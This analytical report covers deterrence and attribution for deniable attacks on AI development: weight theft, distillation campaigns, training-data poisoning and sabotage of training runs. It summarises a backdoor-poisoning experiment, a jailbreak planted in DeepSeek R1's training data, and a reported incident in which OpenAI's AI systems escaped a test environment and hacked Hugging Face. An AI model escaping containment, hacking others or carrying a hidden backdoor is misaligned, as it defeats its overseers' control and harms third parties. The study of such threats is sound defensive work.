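An act that sacrifices less can still work. If it reduces a state's payoff by 30, the resolute state expects a net gain of 10, while the irresolute state expects a gain of 0.4 × 40 = 16 before the reduction and a net loss of 14 after it.

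| Cost of the act | Chance that the rival sees and traces it | Resolute state's net gain from acting | Irresolute state's net gain from acting | Who acts | Chance that the state is resolute if the rival sees nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | −10 | Resolute only | 0% |
| 50 | 0.4 | −10 | −34 | Neither | 50% |
| 30 | 0.4 | 10 | −14 | Resolute only | 37.5% |

The last figure can be checked by counting 1,000 such disputes, half of them with a resolute state. All 500 resolute states act, but the rival sees and traces only 200 of those acts. The other 300 resolute states appear silent, as do the 500 irresolute ones, so 37.5 percent of the 800 seemingly silent states are resolute. A rival that presses one of them therefore has a 37.5 percent chance of facing a state that will fight, a risk it would not run if every act were visible.

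The assumption that the rival presses on after silence matters. A rival cautious enough to back down at a 37.5 percent chance of facing a resolute state would also back down at 50 percent, before anyone had acted, so a resolute state would have no reason to signal.

The example also shows that the useful range of costs narrows when an act might not be seen and traced. To separate the two states, an act must cost more than the irresolute state expects to gain and less than the resolute state expects to gain. That range is 40 to 100 for an act in plain view, and 16 to 40 for an act with a 0.4 chance of being seen and traced. An act that costs 30 would not separate the states in plain view, because an irresolute state could profit from copying it for as long as the rival believed it.

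Both sides also need to know roughly how visible the act is. If a rival wrongly believed it would see and trace 70 percent of such acts, then after seeing and tracing none, it would put the chance that its opponent is resolved at about 23 percent instead of 37.5 percent. This overconfidence in its intelligence service would make it more willing to press on.

### What the rival has to know

For a costly signal to work, the rival must notice the act, trace it to the sender and understand what it is about. The act must also involve a sacrifice or risk that a bluffer would not accept, and the rival must know enough about that sacrifice or risk to recognize this.

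A visible move informs an adversary's leaders only if the people who notice it tell them. Dixit and colleagues recount that Soviet personnel in Cuba saw American U-2 spy planes overhead in October 1962 but did not report them to Moscow. The Soviet leaders were apparently surprised when the Americans announced that they had found the missiles.

China's entry into the Korean War shows how even a very expensive act can fail as a signal if the other side does not know about it. In 1950 the Chinese government tried to warn the United States not to occupy all of North Korea. Schelling thought that the Americans had missed, misunderstood or disbelieved the warning. China then sent its army across the border in secret. Schelling suggested that an open and early entry might have persuaded the United Nations forces to stop where they were. The secret one gave China "stunning tactical advantages but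 no prospect of deterrence".

An act can be hard to trace even when its effects are plain. Schelling observed that demands to end subversion or support for insurgents tend to be unclear, because such activity is complex and "hard to observe or attribute".

For many of the hidden acts that matter in AI, what a state spends is weak evidence of its resolve. A state that steals a rival's model weights would probably want them whether or not it was willing to fight over anything. Outsiders may also find it hard to judge how much the state spent. The thief may have spent years breaking into the company's network or simply paid one employee, and the company might find the same evidence of copying in either case.

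### Which signals fail first

Audience costs are probably the first thing lost when an act is deniable. Voters, legislators and allies can punish a leader for abandoning a threat only if they know the leader made it. Suppose a government secretly slows a rival's training run, then drops the matter when the rival refuses to negotiate. Nobody at home can accuse it of backing down. Even if the rival's investigators identify the government, they cannot conclude that it has made retreat harder for itself, because it could back down without political punishment. They may still learn something from the act in other ways, as scholars who study covert communication argue.

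States sometimes choose deniable acts because they are easier to retreat from. Schelling described how a state can test a commitment by crossing a line and claiming that the trespass was accidental or unauthorized. If nobody objects, it can go further. If it meets resistance, it can withdraw without appearing to back down, an option it would give up by tying its hands. He thought that Soviet-bloc countries used "volunteers" in a similar way, and China did the same with its pilots in the scenario for SIGMA II-64.

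Physical commitments depend less on an audience. An army that has burned the bridge behind it must fight even if nobody reports it, and a secret mobilization still improves a state's chances in a war. But these commitments deter an enemy only if it knows about them. Likewise, a state that secretly raises the shared risk of war endangers both sides without giving its rival a reason to be more careful.

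Sunk costs probably remain the most informative kind of signal when acts are deniable. The sender has spent the money whether or not anyone finds out, so a rival that traces the act can still consider what kind of sender would have been willing to pay for it. But even in the worked example, which used a sunk cost, the resolute state gave up on the more expensive act, and its rival usually didn't see the cheaper one when the state tried it.

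### Fixing the meaning of a signal in advance

Sawada and colleagues recently extended Fearon's analysis. In their model, a defender holds something a challenger wants, and only the defender knows whether it is resolute. The defender sends a signal, the challenger decides whether to attack, and the defender then decides whether to fight.

In one of their numerical illustrations, the prize is worth 3 to a resolute defender and 0.8 to an irresolute one. A challenger certain of meeting resistance would still attack 60 percent of the time. An irresolute defender that successfully posed as resolute would therefore keep the prize 40 percent of the time, for an expected gain of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. A sunk-cost signal has to cost at least that much to discourage bluffing. The same calculation gave 16 in the mobilization example, where 0.4 was instead the chance that the rival saw and traced the act.

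An audience cost has to be larger, about 0.53, because a bluffer incurs it only if the challenger attacks, which happens 60 percent of the time. As Fearon found, tying hands remains the better choice for the defender if a leader can create audience costs large enough to stop bluffing or to make even an irresolute defender fight. But Sawada and colleagues note that evidence for such large audience costs is thin. When audience costs are too small, irresolute defenders bluff, and challengers sometimes attack them. Because challengers cannot tell bluffers from resolute defenders, they also attack resolute defenders they would otherwise have left alone, which makes war more likely than with sunk costs.

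Sawada and colleagues propose that the defender commit, before it knows how resolute it will be, to a rule about which costly action it will take in each case. It could do this through a law or an automated system, and would remain free to fight or give way. They see a partial precedent in the American DEFCON system, which links threat levels to prearranged military measures. Under such a rule, an irresolute defender can no longer copy a resolute one, so the two actions only have to look different. In the illustration, the cost of the signal falls to 0.1, the smallest amount available.

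The rule can reverse the usual meaning of a costly act. If the defender is more likely than not to be resolute, it saves money by having the irresolute type take the costly action. A challenger who sees the defender do nothing then concludes that it is resolute. This matters for deniable acts because what a rival should infer from seeing no action depends on what each type of state would have done and whether the rival would have seen it.

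Sawada and colleagues assume that the challenger knows the rule and always sees the action. If the challenger saw and traced the action only 40 percent of the time, the reversed rule would be much less informative. Out of 1,000 defenders, half of them resolute, the challenger would see no action from all 500 resolute ones and 300 of the irresolute ones. A defender that did not appear to act would then have a 62.5 percent chance of being resolute, instead of 100 percent. An irresolute defender would also have a reason to hide the action the rule requires.

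## What theft, poisoned training and stalled runs look like to the victim

The victim of a hidden act starts with its own records, such as network logs, test scores and charts of training progress. These can reveal a lot about some acts and almost nothing about others, and ordinary accidents often leave similar traces.

### Copied weights

Someone who steals a model's weights copies a set of files. The owner still has the originals, and the model goes on answering customers as before. The files can also be surprisingly small. The K2 Team (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, list the weights of their largest model at 758 gigabytes, which would fit on a portable drive. (The university gives these weights away, so nobody needs to steal them. The leading American models may well be larger.)

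A company is most likely to notice the theft of its model's weights from a log entry showing that somebody opened or sent files they had no reason to touch. But copies of weights routinely leave training clusters. The K2 Team saved a checkpoint, a complete copy of the unfinished model, about every 250 training steps, and a scheduled program uploaded finished checkpoints to Amazon's storage service as a backup. The company can spot an extra transfer of several hundred gigabytes only if it has already decided which transfers are legitimate.

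If the logs contain no sign of theft, the owner may have to wait for its consequences to appear. It would be a strong hint if a rival's model made the same odd mistakes as the owner's. A rival's sudden improvement is a much weaker hint, because the rival may have hired somebody, read a paper or had the same idea. If the thief only runs the copy in private, the owner may never have a reason to investigate.

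The suspects include states, competitors, employees and probably criminals. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI systems, leaves criminal groups off its list of main suspects for corrupting models because they would make much more money by stealing the weights. An owner who finds evidence of copying therefore has to consider that the thief may have wanted only money.

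### Distillation through ordinary accounts

A company that sells access to its model receives every question a distiller asks, on its own servers or its partners', but it may not know who is asking or what they will do with the answers. A request for a worked solution to a math problem looks much the same whether it comes from a student, a software firm or a rival laboratory.

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies that they said had distilled American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said that since at least late 2024 these companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) over millions of exchanges with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They accused Moonshot of using a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

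The agencies also described how the companies hid. Some requests went through cloud providers, or through resellers whose systems automatically obscure user information. Others went through a gray market of proxies known as "transfer stations", which get around the American companies' geographic restrictions and make users harder to trace. Teams of developers shared premium subscriptions that their employers had bought in bulk. If an American company blocked one route, software switched the traffic to another. Because the requests came through many providers, no single one was likely to see the whole campaign.

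The agencies told American companies to look for such campaigns by checking for accounts whose use is out of proportion to their subscription, new accounts that immediately run at the maximum, and traffic on the scale of a large business. Each of these could have an innocent explanation, such as a start-up that has just changed suppliers and uses its new account heavily from the first day. The signs are more convincing in combination, which is partly why the agencies wanted companies to share what they see.

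The agencies named the companies with confidence but did not establish that a state was behind them. They wrote only that the extraction had taken place "likely with Chinese government awareness". A government can be aware of something without having ordered it, paid for it or approved of it, and "likely" means that it may not have known.

China responded the next day. Its foreign ministry called on the United States to stop making unfounded accusations, as Chan (2026) reports in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. The commerce ministry gave a longer answer, which the newsletter Sinocism translated in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). Its spokesperson said that the allegations had no basis in fact or law, that distillation was a normal technique which American companies used on Chinese models, and that the United States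 was applying double standards. The spokesperson added that China was willing to discuss AI with the United States, but would take countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese firms.

The ministry had already combined these arguments in July, when it answered an accusation about Kimi K3. In its introduction to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) observes that the ministry flatly denied the distillation while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries. If American companies published logs that disproved the denial, the ministry could still use the second argument. The two governments would then dispute whether the act was hostile, even if they agreed about who did it.

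Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, complained that the American agencies had provided no evidence. Outsiders are poorly placed to check the accusation because the American companies hold most of the relevant records. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party repeated the finding and referred to proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. But their investigation drew partly on the September advisory, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

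If the agencies are right, investigators can identify the companies behind a campaign designed to hide them. Public attribution was slow. OpenAI and Anthropic accused several Chinese companies early in 2026, and the White House made a similar accusation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The agencies published their list of six companies nearly two years after they say the activity began. Some of this delay may have been deliberate, since a government can know who did something well before it says so. The accusation about Kimi K3 came faster, within weeks of the model's release in July.

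The agencies also advised American companies to subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, so that the distillers gain less. If a distiller's next model then performed poorly, the distiller would have to work out whether its method was bad or someone had tampered with the data. According to the agencies, the Chinese companies already run sophisticated quality checks to catch such countermeasures.

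### Poisoned training data

Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can put harmful documents where a developer is likely to collect them, without breaking into the company, and the developer sees only a few more pages among billions.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be an impractical number of documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Here, the trigger was a phrase meant to make the model write gibberish.

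The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, on about 20 tokens of text per weight. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, 72 in all. They then gave the models 300 ordinary passages to continue, with and without the trigger phrase, and measured how garbled the continuations were.

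One hundred poisoned documents were too few to create a reliable backdoor in models of any size. With 250, the backdoor worked in models of every size, although the largest was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data. Without the trigger phrase, the models wrote normally.

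A developer who tests such a model without knowing the phrase is unlikely to notice anything, which is why Souly and colleagues warn that typical evaluations can miss backdoors. In a separate experiment, they gave an existing model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, and the backdoor gradually weakened as they continued training the model on clean text only. A developer could therefore remove much of a backdoor by accident and never learn that anyone had planted it.

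The largest model in the main experiment was small by current standards. The K2 Team's flagship has about 375 billion weights and was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens before its later stages of training. In that much text, 250 documents of the same length would make up about one token in 36 million, and the experiment does not show that so few would be enough. Anthropic acknowledged that the pattern might not hold for larger models or for more complex behavior, such as writing flawed code. It also argued that the main difficulty for attackers is getting their documents into a developer's dataset, rather than writing enough of them.

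Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They expect developers to detect most sabotage fairly easily because a weaker model scores worse on tests. They think developers can also find a consistent political slant by asking the model enough political questions. Backdoors are harder to find because they can stay dormant during testing. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about a future model that works secretly for an attacker across many situations, with no trigger to find.

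Tests that reveal a problem may not show whether someone caused it deliberately. The K2 Team found that its small models tended to get stuck repeating themselves after extensive training on long tasks. The team attributed the loops to its own training and added a short extra stage to correct them, but someone familiar with gibberish backdoors might have suspected poisoning.

Flaws in AI-written code are even harder to interpret, because every coding model makes some mistakes. Banerjee and Aarne open their report with a fictional story, set in 2028, in which Chinese operatives poison an American coding model. The model adds security flaws only to software that looks American, and few enough to pass as ordinary errors. The company discovers the poisoning about nine months later, and by then nobody can easily tell which of the code written in the meantime is safe.

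They also give a real example from 2025, when a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then get around the model's safety restrictions. The case was easy to trace because Pliny co-wrote an account of it. A government's agents would not want credit, so publicly known cases may be a poor guide to how often poisoning happens.

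Where poisoned data turns up can narrow the list of suspects. Anyone can post it on the public web, but a company's later training stages mostly use private data, which an attacker usually needs inside access to corrupt. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely culprits. They rate insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely, and note that an insider may be working for a foreign state.

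Their remaining suspect is an AI system pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. A related incident happened in July 2026, though it was a break-in rather than poisoning. OpenAI said that its own AI systems had escaped a testing environment and hacked into another AI company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*). OpenAI reportedly took ten days to tell the victim, Hugging Face (James, 2026, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*). A government investigating a similar intrusion during a crisis might spend those ten days looking for a foreign state behind it.

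### How often large runs fail

Engineers quickly notice when a training run stops, but large runs stop often. The chips (GPUs) usually work in step, so one broken part can halt them all. The engineers then restart the run from the last checkpoint. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Hardware failures caused 78 percent of them, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults.

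Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) describe Meta's more recent experience with larger clusters in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*. On a job with about 32,000 chips, they recorded 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. Hardware again caused 78 percent of them. At 100,000 chips, they expect a failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. A conventional restart takes up to 10 minutes at that size, so the cluster would make progress only about 44 percent of the time. They raised that figure to 80 percent by redesigning the system so that most chips continue while a broken group recovers. A saboteur who caused one extra failure a day there would increase the daily total by little more than 1 percent.

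A slow run can be harder to diagnose than a stopped one. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between chips, describes "gray failures", in which a part keeps working but performs badly. Failures of this kind caused by network congestion last 72 minutes on average, and hardware faults can slow a run for much longer.

Together, such losses can be large. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 21.9-day run on 6,144 chips in which only 77 percent of the time went into progress that the engineers kept. Interruptions and other operational events took up the equivalent of about five days. The figure rose to 92.3 percent in the last fifth of the training steps, after the engineers introduced a batch of fixes. An attacker could have caused several hours of the earlier losses without making the total look strange.

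A run can also keep going without getting better. Engineers track the "loss", a measure of the model's prediction errors that should fall during training. In the K2 Team's largest run, the loss spiked 376 times. The team had to go back more than 250 steps on 40 occasions, once by more than 4,000. Researchers have linked such spikes to ordinary features of training, including settings that make a model learn too fast.

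The accidental fault that most resembles subtle sabotage is silent data corruption, in which a defective chip gives wrong answers without reporting an error. Meta attributed six of the Llama 3 interruptions to it, and Google estimated that it occurred every week or two during Gemini's training, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of these faults. In the newer Meta job, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from silent corruption and other numerical errors to only seven servers. Finding the causes took several hours to several days. In one case, the corruption affected only 32 of the model's 2 trillion weights.

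ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, has had similar difficulties. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 38,236 failures with clear error signals over three months and 5,948 without them. The same symptom often had different causes. Some jobs hung because of a network fault and others because an engineer had chosen the wrong settings. An invalid numerical result could come from bad data, a coding error or a defective chip. In one case, engineers tested for more than eight hours before they identified the faulty machines.

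Engineers also stop runs on purpose. ByteDance's staff did so 9,582 times in the same period to change code or data, or 17 percent of the incidents they recorded.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two language models, describes a later stage of training in which software grades a model's attempts at a task and the model learns from the grades. The engineers had to restart one run because the grader had become unreachable over the network. Either a misconfigured router or an intruder could cause such a failure.

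Salpekar and colleagues classified all but 1 percent of the interruptions in their newer job, but their categories mostly identify the part that failed. An entry such as "software bug" does not show whether somebody introduced the bug deliberately.

### Stuxnet and the faulty centrifuges

Something similar happened at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010, changed the speed of the plant's centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, while showing the operators normal readings. Iran's centrifuges were unreliable anyway, and the plant's engineers reportedly blamed the damage on bad parts or their own mistakes. After the program had spread to computers far from the plant, outside researchers worked out what it did. Press reports attributed Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially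 acknowledged it.

A saboteur of a large training run has the same kind of cover, because parts of a run often fail on their own. Stuxnet also produced false readings, and an intruder who can slow a run may similarly be able to alter its logs, which could mislead a company that relies on them. Recovery is easier for an AI company than it was for Iran, which had to replace broken centrifuges. A company with clean checkpoints can usually resume a run from an earlier point.

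Banerjee and Aarne cited Stuxnet as a precedent for state sabotage of military technology. They thought states were unlikely to sabotage AI models yet, because the United States and China were not in an urgent race and AI was not yet essential to weapons development, but they expected this to change. They also considered it quite plausible that an attacker would slow a rival's AI development by introducing bugs into its training systems, especially during an intense arms race.

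### The odds that a stall is sabotage

An invented example shows how much a stall should worry a government. Here, a stall means a serious delay that ordinary repairs have not fixed. Suppose that:

- saboteurs attack 2 percent of large training runs;
- 90 percent of the attacked runs stall;
- 20 percent of the other runs stall anyway.

In this example, saboteurs attack 20 of 1,000 runs, and 18 of those stall. Of the other 980, 196 stall for innocent reasons. Sabotage nearly always causes a stall, but it accounts for only 18 of the 214 stalls, or about 8 percent, because far more runs are never attacked.

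Investigators might then find a clue, such as an unexplained change to the training software, that is ten times as likely in a sabotaged run as in an innocent one. If it appears in half of the sabotaged runs and one in twenty of the innocent stalled ones, then on average 9 of the 18 sabotaged runs would show it, along with 9.8 of the 196 innocent ones. Even with a clue that sounds damning, the chance of sabotage would be 9 out of 18.8, or about 48 percent.

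The result depends heavily on how common sabotage is to begin with:

| Share of runs that saboteurs attack | Chance of sabotage after a stall | After a stall and one clue | After a stall and two independent clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |
| 2% | 8% | 48% | 90% |
| 10% | 33% | 83% | 98% |

Two officials who agree about every piece of evidence can therefore disagree about the conclusion. After a single clue, an official who thinks a rival attacks one run in ten will be fairly sure of sabotage, while one who thinks it attacks one in 500 will still consider sabotage unlikely. The first official's estimate may be more reasonable during a crisis than it was a month earlier, because the rival has more to gain from a delay.

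The last column requires independent clues. An odd login and an odd file change may both come from the same engineer's late-night repair, in which case they should count as little more than one clue.

Investigators would also struggle to justify the factor of ten. They could search old incident reports to see how often a clue appears in innocent stalls, but they would need confirmed cases of sabotage to learn how often it appears in those. Companies could get some of this data by having a trusted team sabotage test runs, though the team's methods might differ from a real attacker's.

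A stall would be stronger evidence of sabotage if systems were more reliable. If 5 percent of unsabotaged runs stalled, instead of 20 percent, the chance of sabotage would be about 27 percent after a stall and about 79 percent after a stall with one clue. Engineers who fix ordinary faults to save money therefore also make sabotage harder to hide. Brief interruptions are useless as evidence because almost every large run has some. Learning that a run has had one leaves the chance of sabotage at about 2 percent.

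All these figures are for sabotage by anyone. A government that is 90 percent sure of sabotage still has to split that probability among insiders, competitors and foreign states before it can decide whom to punish.

### What could give a saboteur away

Investigators may be less helpless than the example suggests. Meta's engineers have a tool that collects data from every chip at least every 20 seconds and looks for the machine that is holding up the rest. Salpekar and colleagues tested it by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures in smaller jobs, and it identified the right server 97.8 percent of the time. In the remaining cases, the server was on a short list of candidates. The test covered failures that made a job hang, which are easier to notice than a slight slowdown. Locating a machine does not explain why it failed, but investigators then know where to look for tampering and whose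 access to check.

Engineers can also rerun part of the training from a checkpoint saved before the trouble, using the same data and code on different machines. If the problem disappears, they have reason to suspect the original machines, and if it returns, they can check the data and the code. Salpekar and colleagues find chips that make silent errors in a similar way, by running identical training on many servers and looking for one whose results differ. Banerjee and Aarne add that crude tampering with the weights is fairly easy to detect, because the model's errors suddenly increase compared with the saved records.

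A saboteur also has to choose between doing a lot of damage and staying hidden. One extra failure a day may go unnoticed in a huge cluster, but it will not delay a rival by months. To make a three-month run take six months, the saboteur would have to waste half of the run's time, and a company that measures lost time to a tenth of a percent would investigate long before then. The saboteur could spread the damage over many small faults, but each one gives someone another chance to find physical or digital evidence. The saboteur could avoid some of this difficulty by corrupting the model in a way that shows only near the end of the run, but would have to get past the developers' checks along the way.

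The saboteur's own people are another risk, because a large operation needs planners, technicians and perhaps a recruited employee, any of whom might talk or make a mistake. The victim's government may intercept their messages or have a source inside the rival's intelligence service, and such evidence can be far stronger than anything in a server log. An intercepted order to slow a particular run could be hundreds of times more likely if the run was sabotaged than if it was not. In the example, a clue 200 times more likely under sabotage would raise the chance of sabotage from 8 percent to about 95 percent.

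A government might be reluctant to share such evidence because doing so could expose the source. The evidence might also arrive too late. Spies can take months to report, and leaders in a crisis may have only days to decide whether a stalled run was an attack.

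## Deterrence when the culprit is uncertain

A government may have to respond to a stalled run before its spies can report. In the stalled-run example, the chance of sabotage was 48 percent after one suspicious clue. Suppose the government's analysts also think that, if the run was sabotaged, there is a 60 percent chance the main rival did it. The chance that the rival is guilty is then 0.48 × 0.6, or about 29 percent.

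Suppose too that the government gains 10 by punishing a guilty rival, because this discourages further attacks, and loses 15 by punishing an innocent one, because this starts a needless conflict. Retaliation then gains 10 about 29 percent of the time and loses 15 the other 71 percent, for an average loss of about 8. It breaks even only if the rival is 60 percent likely to be guilty.

| Chance that the stall was sabotage | Chance that the rival did it, if anyone did | Chance that the rival is guilty | Average result of retaliating |
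|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 60% | 29% | −7.8 |
| 48% | 100% | 48% | −3.0 |
| 100% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | +5.3 |

Even with proof that the training run was sabotaged, retaliating would be no better than holding back, because someone other than the rival might be responsible. Proof that only the rival could have sabotaged the run would not be enough either, because the run might have stalled on its own. A rival that understands this has less to fear from attacking.

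### A model with several suspects

Weak attribution obviously weakens a threat, since a punishment that follows only half of all attacks is less frightening than one that follows them all. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, showed that it also links the potential attackers to one another, even if they have no dealings. Their model works as follows:

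1. At most one of several potential attackers gets an opportunity to attack, and decides whether to take it. Only that attacker knows how much it would gain.
2. The defender receives a signal, which stands for everything it has learned about a possible attack, such as the systems affected, the servers used and the style of any malicious code. The signal may be that nothing unusual has happened.
3. The defender estimates how likely each suspect is to be guilty, using both the signal and its knowledge of how often each one attacks.
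4. The defender retaliates against one or more suspects, or against nobody.

An attacker that suffers retaliation loses 1. The defender's payoff is *y* for punishing a guilty party and *y* − 1, which is negative, for punishing an innocent one. The defender therefore retaliates when the chance of guilt is greater than 1 − *y*. The stalled-run figures, a gain of 10 and a loss of 15, are in the ratio 0.4 to 0.6, so *y* is 0.4 and the threshold is 60 percent.

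A potential attacker compares its gain with how much attacking would *raise* its chance of punishment. The defender might punish it even if it doesn't attack, because of a false alarm or somebody else's attack. A government that blames the same rival for every mishap therefore deters that rival poorly, since the rival is punished whether or not it attacks.

The defender can make three kinds of mistake. It can raise a false alarm, as the Democratic National Committee did in 2018 when it told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database. The attempt was a test by hackers the party's Michigan branch had hired. The defender can also fail to detect an attack, as Iran did with Stuxnet, or identify the wrong attacker. In 1998, three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel broke into American military networks. The intrusions seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, and American investigators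 initially blamed Iraq. The United States even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi.

Baliga and colleagues assume that the defender would always want to punish an attacker it had identified with certainty. This sets aside the question of resolve, which Schelling and Fearon focused on, and isolates the effects of not knowing whom to punish.

### How one attacker shelters the others

Suppose the rival sabotages 12 of 1,000 training runs and a third country sabotages 8. After a run stalls and one suspicious clue turns up, the chance that the third country is guilty is about 19 percent. Investigators then find a server in that country, a discovery ten times as likely if the country is guilty as if it is innocent. The chance that it is guilty rises to 70 percent, and the government retaliates.

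Suppose the rival triples its attacks to 36. The third country still attacks 8 runs, but after the stall and the first clue, the chance that it is guilty is only 12 percent. The server raises this to 58 percent, just below the threshold, so the third country escapes punishment for the same act on the same evidence.

In the model, the third country would respond by attacking more. Its attacks would make the rival slightly less suspect, encouraging it to attack more too. This process is limited because suspicion depends mainly on how often each party attacks compared with the others. If every attacker doubled its attacks, none would look less suspicious. Baliga and colleagues prove that the model has only one equilibrium, whereas many theories of crime waves allow for both a peaceful outcome and a violent one.

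A defender also cannot safely ignore the less aggressive suspects. If it assumed that every attack came from the worst offender, the others could attack without risking retaliation. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, Baliga and colleagues warned that if the United States focused only on China and Russia, it would tempt other adversaries to be more aggressive.

The model assumes that defenders know how inclined each suspect is to attack. They may not know this in an AI crisis, because governments have decades of experience with network intrusions but very little with sabotaged training runs.

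### When better evidence helps and when it backfires

In the model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence because each remaining alarm is more likely to be real, which makes the defender more willing to act on it. In the stalled-run example, cutting innocent stalls from 20 to 5 percent of runs would raise the chance that the rival is guilty after one clue from 29 to about 47 percent. The defender's average loss from retaliating would then fall from 8 to about 3.

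Detecting more attacks also helps if the defender can tell who committed the newly detected ones, or if its ability to tell attackers apart stays the same. It can backfire if the new detections make the attackers harder to tell apart. Baliga and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example in which Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only when it is more than 75 percent sure who is guilty.

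At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks. One signal usually means Israel attacked, and another can only mean Saudi Arabia did, so Iran retaliates after both. Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it had missed, but they produce the signal that only Saudi attacks had produced. That signal is now ambiguous, so Iran stops retaliating after it, and Saudi Arabia attacks more often. Some Saudi attacks produce the signal that usually means Israel, so Iran becomes less sure about that signal too and stops retaliating altogether. Both countries end up attacking at every opportunity, even though Iran detects more attacks than before.

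A defender can even be worse off after learning to recognize conclusive evidence. In another of their examples, the United States tries to deter North Korea and at first relies on tracing attacks to North Korean servers. It then discovers a piece of code that only North Korea uses and that appears in a quarter of North Korean attacks. When the code is missing, American officials are more likely to suspect a false alarm, so they retaliate less often. North Korea then attacks a third of the time, up from a quarter.

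Both results require the attackers to know roughly how good the defender's evidence is. An improvement they don't know about cannot make the defender worse off. The model also leaves out repairs. An AI company that installs new monitoring and finds tampering it cannot trace to a culprit may not deter anyone, but it can return to a clean checkpoint and save months of work. That benefit alone might justify the monitoring.

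### Deciding in advance

Once an attack has happened, a defender can no longer prevent it and must weigh the benefit of punishing a suspect against the risk of punishing the wrong one. A defender that chooses its policy beforehand can also count the attacks its threat would prevent, so it has a reason to promise more retaliation than it would later want to carry out. Governments can make such promises more binding by publishing a military doctrine or authorizing commanders to respond without asking first.

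Baliga and colleagues find that this kind of commitment makes every potential attacker less likely to attack, though the best policy can involve retaliating less after weak signals. In one example with a single attacker, an uncommitted defender retaliates half the time after either a weak or a strong signal. A committed defender retaliates three-quarters of the time after a strong signal and never after a weak one. Attacks fall, so a larger share of the weak signals are false alarms.

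They therefore question a proposal by Richard Clarke and Robert Knake to hold governments responsible for any cyberattack that originates in their territory. A server's location is weak evidence of who launched an attack, so a government that always acted on it would often punish the wrong party. They also advise directing extra threats at the adversaries most likely to be deterred by them, who may not be the most aggressive ones.

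In the model, adding a more destructive weapon to the defender's options for retaliation always strengthens deterrence, but adding a milder one can weaken it. A defender unsure who attacked will be tempted to use the milder weapon in cases where it would otherwise use the harsher one, and attackers will expect this.

This conclusion is risky to apply to a crisis between nuclear powers. The game ends when the defender retaliates, so a wrongly accused country cannot hit back. Baliga and colleagues also acknowledge leaving out some objections to harsh retaliation, such as the danger of normalizing the first use of nuclear weapons.

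### Knowing who did it and staying silent

Even a government that knows who attacked it may say nothing. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Israel's destruction of a nuclear facility that Syria was building. Syria could easily have worked out who was responsible, but did not immediately acknowledge the attack or blame Israel. When China halted exports of rare earths to make Japan release a detained fishing captain, Japan did not accuse China directly. Neither victim had a good way to retaliate, and making an accusation without retaliating would have made it look weak.

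Edwards and colleagues model this as a "blame game" between an attacker and a victim. The attacker is vulnerable to blame if, for example, the victim can hit back or exposure would damage the attacker diplomatically. The victim may or may not know whether the attacker is vulnerable.

A victim that knows the attacker is vulnerable always blames it. If it knows the attacker is not vulnerable, it blames it only when silence would be worse. A victim that does not know has to estimate the odds. Suppose the victim gains 10 by blaming a vulnerable attacker, loses 15 by blaming an invulnerable one, and neither gains nor loses by staying silent. It should blame the attacker if the attacker is more than 60 percent likely to be vulnerable. If public anger means the victim loses 5 by staying silent, the threshold falls to 40 percent.

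Public anger helps explain why the United States blamed Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee in 2016, even though President Obama doubted that shaming Russia would have much effect. A government is under less pressure if nobody outside an AI company knows a training run has been sabotaged. It can wait, but the saboteur may then conclude that the attack went unnoticed or that the victim is afraid to respond.

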